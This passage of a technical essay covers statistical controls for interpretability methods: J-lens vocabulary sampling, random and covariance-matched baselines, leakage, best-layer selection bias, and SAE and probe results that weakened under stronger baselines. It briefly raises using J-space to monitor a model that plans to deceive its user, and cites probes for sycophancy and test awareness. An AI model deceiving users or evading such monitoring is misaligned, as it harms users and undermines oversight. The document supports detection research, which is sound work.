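The second factor corrects for the finite vocabulary and makes the error zero when the subset contains every token. With S = 0.2, m = 1,000 and V = 50,000, the standard error is 0.0063, so a thousand tokens are enough unless the difference of interest is very small. The formula measures only the error from the choice of tokens, not from the choice of fitting corpus.

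Metrics that search for the best-fitting tokens behave differently, because their expected value depends on how many tokens there are to search. Take a fixed activation and n random directions in d dimensions. The cosine of each direction with the activation is roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of n such values is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero, so the best cosine is about

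√(2 ln n / d)

At d = 4,096, the approximation gives 0.058 for 1,000 directions and 0.073 for 50,000. Both values are slightly high, as the true averages are nearer 0.051 and 0.066, but the true gap between the two sizes is almost the same. More repeats don't remove this gap, since it is a bias rather than noise.

The bias grows when the metric combines several tokens. If an algorithm picks the best 25 out of 50,000 random directions, they explain about 7% of the squared length of a random activation. The best 25 out of 1,000 explain about 3%. Comparing the whole vocabulary with 1,000 random directions would therefore show a difference of about four percentage points even if the vocabulary had no special relationship to the activation. A control has to match both the number of candidates and the number picked. Real J-lens vectors are correlated, so they behave like a smaller random set, but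 adding candidates still can't make the best fit worse.

Researchers also have to decide how to sample common and rare tokens. A uniform draw consists mostly of rare tokens, such as word fragments and pieces of code, while a draw weighted by how often tokens occur in text consists mostly of common words. Suppose 1,000 common tokens have an average score of 0.5 and the other 49,000 have an average of 0.1. The uniform average is 0.11. If the common tokens make up 80% of running text, the weighted average is 0.42. Both averages are valid, but the first describes the vocabulary and the second describes running text. A safe approach is to divide the vocabulary into frequency bands, sample within each, and report both the separate and combined results.

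Token frequency matters for controls too. In the GPT-2 test, a version of the J-lens map that kept only the largest 1% of its entries scored well by always predicting common tokens. It seemed to beat the logit lens at seven of 11 layers, but it gave only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all generic filler. If the tokens under study are common words such as "fake" and "test", the control tokens should be equally common and equally numerous.

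### J-space and its random-direction control

Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a weighted sum of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so without the limit on k, the vectors could usually combine to produce any activation, and J-space would be the whole space.

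One estimate of how much J-space holds at once comes from rebuilding each activation from K J-lens vectors and increasing K until the next vector improves the reconstruction by less than the next one from an equally large set of random directions. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25. With K set to the median, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the random set explained. The estimate counts vectors rather than concepts, since several related words can represent one concept.

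Using a random set of the same size removes the bias described above. For a random activation in 4,096 dimensions, the 25th direction picked explains about 0.26% of the squared length when there are 50,000 candidates, but about 0.09% when there are only 1,000. A smaller random set would have given a much lower threshold, so the count would have continued past 25. The control also picks the same number of directions from the random set.

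J-lens vectors differ from random directions in more than size. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so if the random directions are spread evenly over the whole space, most of them point where activations hardly vary. J-lens vectors might outperform them just by pointing toward the high-variance directions, whether or not the individual tokens mean anything. J-lens vectors are also correlated with one another, and in the early layers most of their variation lies in a small part of the space.

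A researcher could use a random vocabulary subset to test whether the particular tokens matter. They would reconstruct the activation from the J-lens vectors of tokens related to the text, then from the vectors of equally many unrelated tokens of similar frequency. Both groups come from the same lens, so they share the general properties of J-lens vectors. If the unrelated tokens reconstruct the activation equally well, the words in the reconstruction reveal little about the activation's content.

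A covariance-matched set controls for the high-variance directions because its random directions are drawn to favour the same parts of the space as the J-lens vectors. If J-lens vectors still reconstruct activations better, that preference alone can't explain their advantage, though covariance-matched controls have failures of their own. Gurnee and colleagues used another kind of control to test whether some attention heads, the parts of the model that copy information between positions, specialise in J-space. They rotated all the J-lens vectors together at random, which preserves the angles between them but turns them away from the directions they originally favoured. A rotated set therefore controls for correlations among the vectors but not for the variance of the activations.

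A stricter control would probably lower both capacity estimates. This would weaken the claim that about 25 vectors are active at a time, but strengthen the claim that J-space accounts for only a small part of the activation, because the excess variance would fall further below 10%.

### A design for a lens metric

The results of He et al. are another reason to keep the kind of text separate from the slice. Suppose a researcher ranks four versions of the J-lens on one model by a metric averaged over tokens. The versions might differ in target layer or in which positions are averaged.

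| | Levels | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Lens versions | 4 | object of measurement |
| Kinds of text | 3 (English, Chinese, computer code) | fixed facet |
| Corpus slices | 5 per kind, 100 texts each | random facet, nested in kind, shared by all versions |
| Vocabulary subsets | 5, with 1,000 tokens each | random facet, shared by all versions and slices |
| Scoring prompts | 80 | the same for every lens |
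| Fits | 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 | |
| Scores, averaged over prompts | 60 × 5 = 300 | |

The researcher would rank the versions separately for each kind of text. If the order changes between English and Chinese, an average over the three kinds would hide a real difference. Within one kind, with n_l slices and n_v subsets, the error variance for the ranking is

σ²_vl/n_l + σ²_vs/n_v + σ²_e/(n_l n_v)

Suppose the variance components for version × slice, version × subset and the residual are 4, 1 and 5. One slice and one subset give an error variance of 10. Using five subsets with one slice reduces it to 5.2, and using five of each reduces it to 1.2. Scoring the whole vocabulary would remove the last two components if they come only from sampling tokens, but with one slice the error variance would still be 4.

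Fitting takes most of the compute. He et al. needed about 11 hours on an Nvidia A40 GPU to fit one J-lens on 100 texts for Qwen3.5-9B, and they estimate about 110 hours for 1,000 texts. At 11 hours each, the 60 fits in the table would take about 660 hours.

Anyone who already plans to fit a lens on 1,000 texts can measure how much the lens varies between slices of the corpus with almost no extra computation. The map is an average, so the researcher can save a separate map for each slice of 100 texts, then average the ten to get exactly the same lens. This doesn't work for versions that use the median instead of the mean. Passages from the same document should stay in the same slice to keep the slices independent. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, each slice's set of maps takes about 1 GB at 16-bit precision.

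Each of the ten maps is fitted on only 100 texts, so they vary more than the full 1,000-text lens would. If the metric changes smoothly with the map, its variance for the full lens is about a tenth as large. Top tokens can switch abruptly, so for them the researcher can average five of the maps into one lens and the other five into another, then count how often the two lenses give different top tokens on the same activations. If the lens will be used to interpret individual transcripts, the researcher should report this rate alongside the average score.

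## Building a baseline that has the method's advantages

Repeating a measurement on new prompts, seeds and corpora shows how stable a score is, but not how much of that score an uninformative procedure would also achieve. Measuring that requires a baseline that matches the method in everything except the claimed property. If the claim is that a probe's direction carries information about testing, the baseline is a direction without that information, built from the same prompts, read at the same layers and tokens, and chosen from as many options. Any other advantage that only the method has widens the gap between the two scores and looks like support for the claim.

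*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) follows this rule closely by training one model on a teacher's choices between two answers and a control model on the same prompts with the choices randomly reassigned. Both models have the same answer vocabulary, number of examples, data order, optimizer and amount of training, so a difference between them comes from the teacher's decisions on particular prompts.

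Small mismatches between a method and its baseline can greatly change the measured gap between them. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose decoder had to stay close to its random starting point. Only one of the four ordinary SAEs had the same learning rate, sparsity and data order as the restricted ones. Another gave the largest gap, but it used half as many features per token, so deleting any one feature removed more of the activation.

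### What each kind of baseline rules out

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a clearly higher score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations, fitting procedure, class sizes | The fitting procedure alone produces the score |
| Random direction | Activations and scoring rule | Almost any direction would do |
| Covariance-matched random direction | The same, plus a preference for directions along which activations vary | Any high-variance direction would do |
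| Randomly initialized model | Architecture, input tokens, fitting procedure | The model's training is irrelevant |
| Text-only classifier | Texts and labels | Word statistics are enough |

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) permutes the training labels and keeps the real test labels. A probe trained this way has nothing to learn, so it should score at chance on average, whatever the class balance.

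Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe learning the task by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, in training and in testing. A probe can get these labels right only by memorizing them. They defined selectivity as

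selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra 0.1 point on the real task is poor evidence that it found more grammar. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4).

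Low selectivity can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on such a control task, although its other tests suggested that the method learned little by itself. It attributes the score to the activations, which contain the identity of the word and so help even when the labels are random. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language, because the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, while in language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

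A control task is more useful when it matches a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use information beyond position.

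Comparing a direction with random ones tests whether it is special. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) altered a year in each biography and had a model split the text into separate claims. The model sometimes restored the true year and sometimes copied the false one. A probe trained on a different dataset of such conflicts separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer, but the middle 95% of random directions at that layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91. The two groups, of 108 and 62 claims, differ in so many ways that chance level is a poor baseline. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat ordinary random directions only at the last layer.

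*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also trains a probe on a random projection, which compresses each activation to 64 random combinations of its values. Unlike a random direction, this projection keeps much of the original information, so it tests how well a compressed representation does and can't serve as a floor.

An untrained model can score above chance too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran the same search for interpretable features on trained and untrained copies of several models. For Qwen 3.5-4B, the trained copy scored 0.801 and the untrained copy 0.608. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.844 and 0.679. In an untrained model, tokens with similar input embeddings stay somewhat similar after passing through the random layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a study of chess models in which probes on an untrained model scored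 0.89 at predicting castling rights, which correlate with the move number and the notation.

Text-only classifiers don't use the model at all. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the activation probes on Gemma, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. The probes may still use something other than wording, but their scores are little evidence that they do. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a similar classifier did much worse than the probe. The classifier and the probe were both trained on synthetic data and tested on other datasets, where the vocabulary of the training set is less useful.

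### Routes of leakage and their repair

Leakage gives a method information about the answer by a route other than the one claimed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, surveyed reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage, affecting 329 papers in total. They also found that leakage accounted for every claim that complex models beat logistic regression at predicting civil war.

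In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a random split left about 61% of test rows with a text that also appeared in training. Keeping all rows with the same text together reduced this to zero. Leakage of this kind can also lower a score. Yen's training data had two versions of each example with opposite labels, and a random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Accuracy at one layer was 24% with the random split, far below chance, and 56% when both versions were kept on the same side of the split.

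A grouped split fixes this, but choosing the group is difficult. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) found that 72% of its test items shared a target answer with the training set, and grouping by answer removed that overlap. It did not also group by documentation topic, because that would have put 96% of the data in one group, so related topics still appear in both the training and test sets. For prompt studies, all wordings of a question belong in the same group. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning each group to a split using a fixed hash of its name, because a seeded shuffle silently reassigns items when the dataset grows.

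A researcher who picks the layer, threshold or prompt with the highest test score has fitted that choice to the test data. Nested selection avoids this by making every choice within the training data. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses its layer by cross-validation on the training set, keeping both members of each pair in the same fold.

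The correction is often small when the signal is strong at many layers. Choosing the layer on held-out data lowered average accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019 in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026). In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the layer fixed in advance came within 0.006 AUROC of the best one on a separate split. The correction matters more for weak effects, because the gain from selection can be as large as the effect.

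The word-count classifier that nearly solved the test-awareness prompts relied on a surface feature. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* treats a near-perfect score as a warning sign. The score of one of its probes, on captions, fell from 0.996 to 0.730 once both classes were presented the same way. In the chess study, a first-layer SAE seemed to reconstruct the board with a score of 0.52. Masking the pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess, lowered the score to 0.01.

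A researcher can match the surface form by putting both classes in every format, as Devbunova did, and then rerun the text-only classifier to see what difference remains. Sometimes the confound is another property inside the model. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, points out that correct answers are usually also the ones a model believes to be correct. Lu fitted directions to correctness and tested them on confident cases where the model's belief was at odds with the correct answer. The directions followed the model's belief in all eight transfers between subjects. Random directions and shuffled labels would not have revealed this, because the probe had found a real signal, the model's belief, that was mislabelled as correctness.

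A fitting corpus that contains the evaluation texts can make a fitted method look more accurate than it is. Suppose a researcher uses least squares to fit a linear map with 4,096 inputs to 6,000 token positions, and the best possible map has an error variance of σ². If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error is 0.32σ² on the positions used for fitting and about 3.2σ² on new ones, a tenfold difference. The J-lens is less affected because it is an average, so one text out of 1,000 has little influence, though one out of ten has much more. The logit lens has no fitting corpus, so it gains nothing from the overlap, and comparing it with a fitted lens that does would be unfair. To prevent this, researchers can remove the evaluation documents and near copies of them from the corpus, then fit the method and any fitted baseline on what remains.

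### Leakage into the baseline

A baseline that contains the effect under study can hide it. This happens easily with random directions matched to the covariance of the activations. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within each class, and the means of two equally large classes are 10 units apart. The direction between the means separates the classes almost perfectly, while a random direction one standard deviation from perpendicular to it has an AUROC of 0.59. If the researcher estimates the covariance from both classes together, it includes the difference between the means. The random directions then tend to align more closely with that difference, and the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.87. Estimating the covariance within each class keeps the baseline at 0.59.

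Something like this may have affected one of Yen's comparisons. No layer beat random directions drawn from the covariance of the claims the probe had to classify, but the last layer did beat those drawn from the covariance of the separate training data.

Selection can also hide an effect. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical text and measured how much worse they did on other styles, such as clinical notes. The average drop was 0.095 when the best layer was chosen separately for each style. It rose to 0.160 when the layer was chosen from textbook data alone, because the harder styles no longer got the layer that worked best for them.

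### The best of 24 layers

Suppose a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels. With 200 prompts in each class, its AUROC at each layer will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A researcher who reports the layer farthest from 0.5 will nearly always appear to have found a signal.

| Independent layers | Expected largest distance from 0.5 | Distance exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
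| 1 | 0.024 | 0.059 |
| 24 | 0.067 | 0.092 |
| 80 | 0.080 | 0.102 |

If the 24 layers were independent, the best layer of a useless probe would have an expected AUROC of about 0.57 or 0.43. It would pass the 0.059 limit for a single layer 71% of the time, so the baseline must also take the maximum over the same layers. Real layers are not independent, since each one adds to the output of the one before, so the expected distance from 0.5 lies between 0.024 and 0.067. Rerunning the layer search on shuffled labels accounts for this without assuming how similar the layers are.

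*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) built such a baseline for measures that distinguish famous names from invented ones in four Polish language models. With 42 names of each kind, a single fixed layer would exceed 0.62 in either direction by chance only 5% of the time. When each shuffle could pick its own best layer, that threshold rose to between 0.70 and 0.74. The real probes scored at least 0.99, well above both thresholds, but a probe scoring 0.68 would have passed the fixed-layer threshold and failed the one that accounts for choosing the best layer.

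A selection floor accounts only for choices that are also searched over in the baseline. Brzezinka clipped extreme activations at the 99th percentile before computing one of the measures. In a check on the smallest model, this setting gave the highest score of the four tried, 0.944 against 0.890 to 0.910 for the others. The shuffles had searched over layers and measures but not over clipping levels. The baseline should also be tuned as the method is. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried two kinds of random starting values for its partly untrained SAEs and used the better one for each baseline.

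Averaging over layers chosen in advance avoids the search. Lu uses the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Averaging may dilute an effect that appears at only a few layers.

None of these shuffles replaces a random-direction baseline. Shuffling both the training and test labels tests whether the labels have any relation to the activations. If the classes differ in many ways, an arbitrary direction can score far above the shuffled-label baseline, as in Yen's data. A claim about one particular direction therefore needs a baseline that keeps the real test labels.

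### Controls that fail

Covariance-matched directions become uninformative when a few dimensions dominate the activations. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used them to test whether directions of interest lie in a subspace related to moral judgement. The test measured how much of a direction falls inside the subspace, on a scale from 0 to 1.

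| Model | Largest dimension's share of variance | Overlap exceeded by 5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 1.4% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1 | 32% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59% | 0.92 |

On Qwen, a direction would need an overlap above 0.92 to stand out, because the random directions tend to align with the same dimension. If one dimension holds 59% of the variance and thousands of others share the rest, about a third of the random directions have a cosine of at least 0.77 with that dimension, and one in twenty has at least 0.92. Any subspace that contains that dimension will then seem to contain the random directions too.

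Reblitz-Richardson's main repair is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation before drawing the directions. This raised the effective number of dimensions from 1.0 to 39 on Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 on Llama. Rescaling can also flatten differences that matter. For a direction linked to refusing requests, it gave an overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the controls. Removing the largest dimensions instead gave 0.21, compared with 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls, which supports the opposite conclusion. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the token position or the prompt format instead of adjusting the baseline further.

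A positive control, a direction that ought to pass, can reveal a broken test. At one token position in OLMo-3, known moral directions had overlaps of 0.40 to 0.47 with a subspace built from other moral directions, below the random threshold of 0.557. A low score for some other direction at that position therefore wouldn't be evidence that it lies outside the subspace. The cause here was a generally narrow range of activations, and rescaling hardly helped. These cases come from one research programme and include only the failures its researchers noticed, so they don't show how common the problem is.

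Directions spread evenly over the whole space have a different weakness in experiments that edit a model's activations. Edits along them may push the model into states it never normally enters and do more damage for that reason alone. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) explains this problem and adds a control that makes edits of the same size along the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE.

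A control can also be too easy to beat. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) prefixed questions with a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. On Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 percentage points. The model then explained its answer, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the explanation drew on the model's record of the cue. A fitted direction predicted the cued option with an R² of 0.95. Erasing it changed the model's prediction of the explanation's next word by 0.28% as much as switching the cue did. Even this small effect was larger than that of the control, a covariance-matched direction, in all three seeds.

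A second baseline changed the conclusion. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels and fitted another direction with the same pipeline. Erasing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of about the same size, so most of the effect did not depend on information about which option the expert had named. Scrambling also changed which pairs of options occurred together in the fitting data, so the match was close but not perfect. A related test passed in a smaller model, but edits along the real direction were about three times as large as along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as along the covariance-matched one. Giving every direction a length of 1 does not make the edits the same size, so edit size needs a separate check.

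### Repeated draws of the baseline

A baseline built from one shuffled labelling or random direction has its own sampling error, because it is one draw from many. In Brzezinka's study, a single shuffle with its own best layer scored between 0.62 and 0.64, well below the 95th percentile across shuffles of 0.70 to 0.74, so a researcher who ran only one shuffle would have set the baseline too low.

A single random baseline can refute a claim more easily than support it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) replaced a trained SAE with one random set of directions and detected the effect of fine-tuning about as strongly. That one set is enough to show that the detection doesn't require trained features. A failure would not have shown that trained features are required, because another random set might have succeeded.

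With B draws, the usual p-value, as given in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), is

p = (1 + number of draws that score at least as high as the method) / (B + 1)

The number of draws limits how small p can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. Yen's 100 shuffled-label probes could reach 0.01 for a single layer, but correcting for choosing the best of 21 layers multiplies this by 21, to 0.21. Yen would have needed at least 420 draws to get below 0.05, however good the probe was.

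### The same prompts, seeds and corpora

The method and baseline should also run under the same conditions, so that the researcher can subtract one score from the other within each condition. Suppose five prompts give these AUROCs:

| Prompt | Method | Baseline, average of 100 draws | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
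| 5 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The average gap between the method and the baseline is 0.05. Treating the columns as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.041 and a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.15. Using the five gaps gives a standard error of 0.003 and an interval from 0.04 to 0.06. The second standard error is smaller because prompts that raise the method's score raise the baseline's almost as much.

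This interval shows that the method beats the average uninformative direction, but some uninformative directions beat that average too. To compare the method with individual draws, the researcher runs each draw through all five prompts and averages its scores. If those averages are normally distributed with mean 0.69 and standard deviation 0.03, about one draw in twenty reaches the method's 0.74. The evidence for the method is then much weaker than the narrow interval suggests.

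The same approach applies to corpora and seeds. The researcher fits the method and the baseline on each corpus slice, with the same data order and starting weights where possible, and subtracts the baseline's score from the method's within each slice. The D-study formula for a ranking gives the error variance of the average gap, using the gap's own variance between prompts, between slices and in the residual. More baseline draws reduce the noise in the baseline's average but do not change the prompt and slice terms.

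When the result is a ratio, such as the share of an effect that the baseline reproduces, the bootstrap can keep the two effects paired. Eftekharizadeh resampled the questions and recomputed both effects on each new sample. The test required the upper end of the 95% interval for the baseline's share to be below one half, so a low estimate could still fail if it was too imprecise.

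## Published effects that shrank under a better baseline

A comparison can mislead if nobody ran the relevant baseline, if the method had an advantage the baseline lacked, or if leakage or selection inflated the score. Published work on SAEs, probes and lenses contains all of these faults.

### Missing baselines

Researchers often take a high automated-interpretation score as evidence that an SAE has found features the model learned in training. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so SAEs trained on it should score much lower. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this baseline on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained and random versions of each model and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described the features,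 then scored the descriptions by fuzzing, which means using each description to judge whether marked tokens activate the feature.

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before Pythia's training began |
| Re-randomized | All weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | The same, but with the trained input and output matrices kept |
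| Control | The input only: each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, and the weights are the trained ones |

On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained version and the three random-weight versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction quality followed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and random-weight versions was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar baseline in 2023 on a one-layer model, where the trained weights scored clearly higher.

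Random weights can score well because a token enters the model as the same vector every time, and random layers don't erase this consistency. One feature from the step-0 model was active on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. The feature doesn't depend on the word's meaning, but a scorer can easily predict where it will be active. The control's scores fall sharply because it breaks the link between a word and its vector.

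An SAE can also find sparse structure in a random network because random weights can preserve structure already in the input. Suppose an input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of mostly zero feature strengths and the columns of D are their directions. A random matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z + W·noise, which is still a sum of a few directions plus noise, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network made its inputs easier to reconstruct sparsely, even when the inputs were pure noise. They leave open whether preserving or creating sparse structure matters more in full-sized models.

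The SAEs' features still differed between trained and random models. When Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate a feature, they found that only the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Only trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to establish that an SAE has found learned computation. They repeated the comparison over several seeds only for the smallest model, so they could have missed modest differences at larger sizes.

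*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. It began with artificial activations in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE architectures each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

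The uneven frequency of the directions helps explain the gap between 71% and 9%. Frequencies in this test varied by a factor of about 20,000, so the most common 9% of directions account for roughly 59% of all activity, and an SAE can reconstruct much of the data from those alone. The result of the companion test is harder to explain, because all directions were equally common. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance there, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned one. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions.

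For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, the study compared trained SAEs with three restricted kinds. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions. A frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

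| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 feature | Sparse probing, 5 features | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's main claim is that restricted SAE baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Those baseline scores come from the best restricted SAE for each metric, and no single restricted SAE comes close to trained SAEs on every metric. Across all models and layers in the seed comparisons, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 tests of explained variance and in 41 of 60 tests of probing and editing.

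The choice of which part of the SAE to freeze also matters. Chanin showed by shuffling decoders that automated interpretation and sparse probing scores depend only on the encoder, which is still trained when the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is therefore a stricter test of those metrics, and the frozen encoder did worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

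The soft-frozen decoder is not really random either, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any concept perpendicular to that point. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, an untrained direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with that concept. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, and fully freezing the decoder lowered it to about 0.56. Learning the directions therefore helps with editing, but a small adjustment seems to be enough for most of the benefit.

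At layer 19 of the same model, every restricted version still scored nearly as high on causal editing as the trained BatchTopK SAE (0.491 to 0.509, against 0.512). The paper recommends reporting the gap to the baselines for each metric, and presents its results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs. The test-awareness probes had the same problem, since Noël's meaningless directions reached at least 70% of the probes' published scores.

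### Baselines that were too weak

An SAE probe is a classifier that takes a few SAE features as input instead of the raw activation. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that such probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. They used the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text, and did the same with each raw dimension for the baseline. The maximum suits features because they are supposed to activate when a concept appears. An individual raw dimension usually doesn't correspond to a concept, so its maximum provides little information.

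Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They used validation data to choose the best of five standard probing methods for each dataset, then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the options. Average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. An ordinary probe did better than an SAE probe when the labels were noisy or the test texts differed from the training texts.

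Reading the whole text seemed to rescue the SAE probes until the baseline could read it too:

| What the SAE probe reads | What the baseline reads | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

The stronger baseline is an attention probe, which learns one direction q that decides how much each token counts and another direction v that reads the answer. If x_t is the activation at token t, its output is

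Σ_t softmax_t(x_t · q) (x_t · v)

The paper describes this comparison as covering 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% may therefore come from only five datasets. This fall is good evidence that the first comparison was unfair, but the percentages are a poor estimate of how often SAE probes win. Kantamneni and colleagues point to the same mismatch in work by Gallifant and colleagues, where the successful SAE probes read many tokens while the baselines read one.

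Goodfire, an interpretability company, replies that evaluations like this one may undervalue SAE probes in practice, because the tasks are mostly well defined, with clean labels and little change between training and test data. This objection is somewhat fair for the main comparison but less so for the whole paper, which includes tests with up to half of the training labels flipped and tests on eight datasets with shifted text.

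Chance can also be too weak a baseline. J-space is the part of an activation that a few J-lens vectors can rebuild. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether it records who does what to whom. This would matter to anyone using J-space to monitor a model, because a model planning to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive the model. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether a person in a sentence was acting or being acted on. Their 2,400 sentences balanced this role against word order and grammatical construction.

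| What the probe reads, at the end of the sentence | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Activation without its J-space part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

J-space seems to contain some information about roles when the baseline is chance (0.50), but an arbitrary subspace of the same rank scores 5.6 points higher on Qwen and 1.6 points higher on each Gemma model. More flexible probes didn't change which scored higher.

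The smaller gaps could be due to the draw of the random subspace, since five draws in a related test on Gemma-3-12B spanned 1.7 points. The control also matches J-space only in rank. It uses the same 16 directions for every sentence, which makes it easy for a probe to use, while the J-space part uses up to 16 J-lens vectors chosen afresh for each activation. A closer control would choose from an equally large set of random directions in the same way, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they estimated J-space's capacity. It is therefore safer to conclude that J-space showed no special access to roles than that it has less information than a random subspace.

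Even the near-perfect scores need careful interpretation, because the probes had learned something specific to each pair of people, such as doctor and nurse. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance for every source, including the whole activation.

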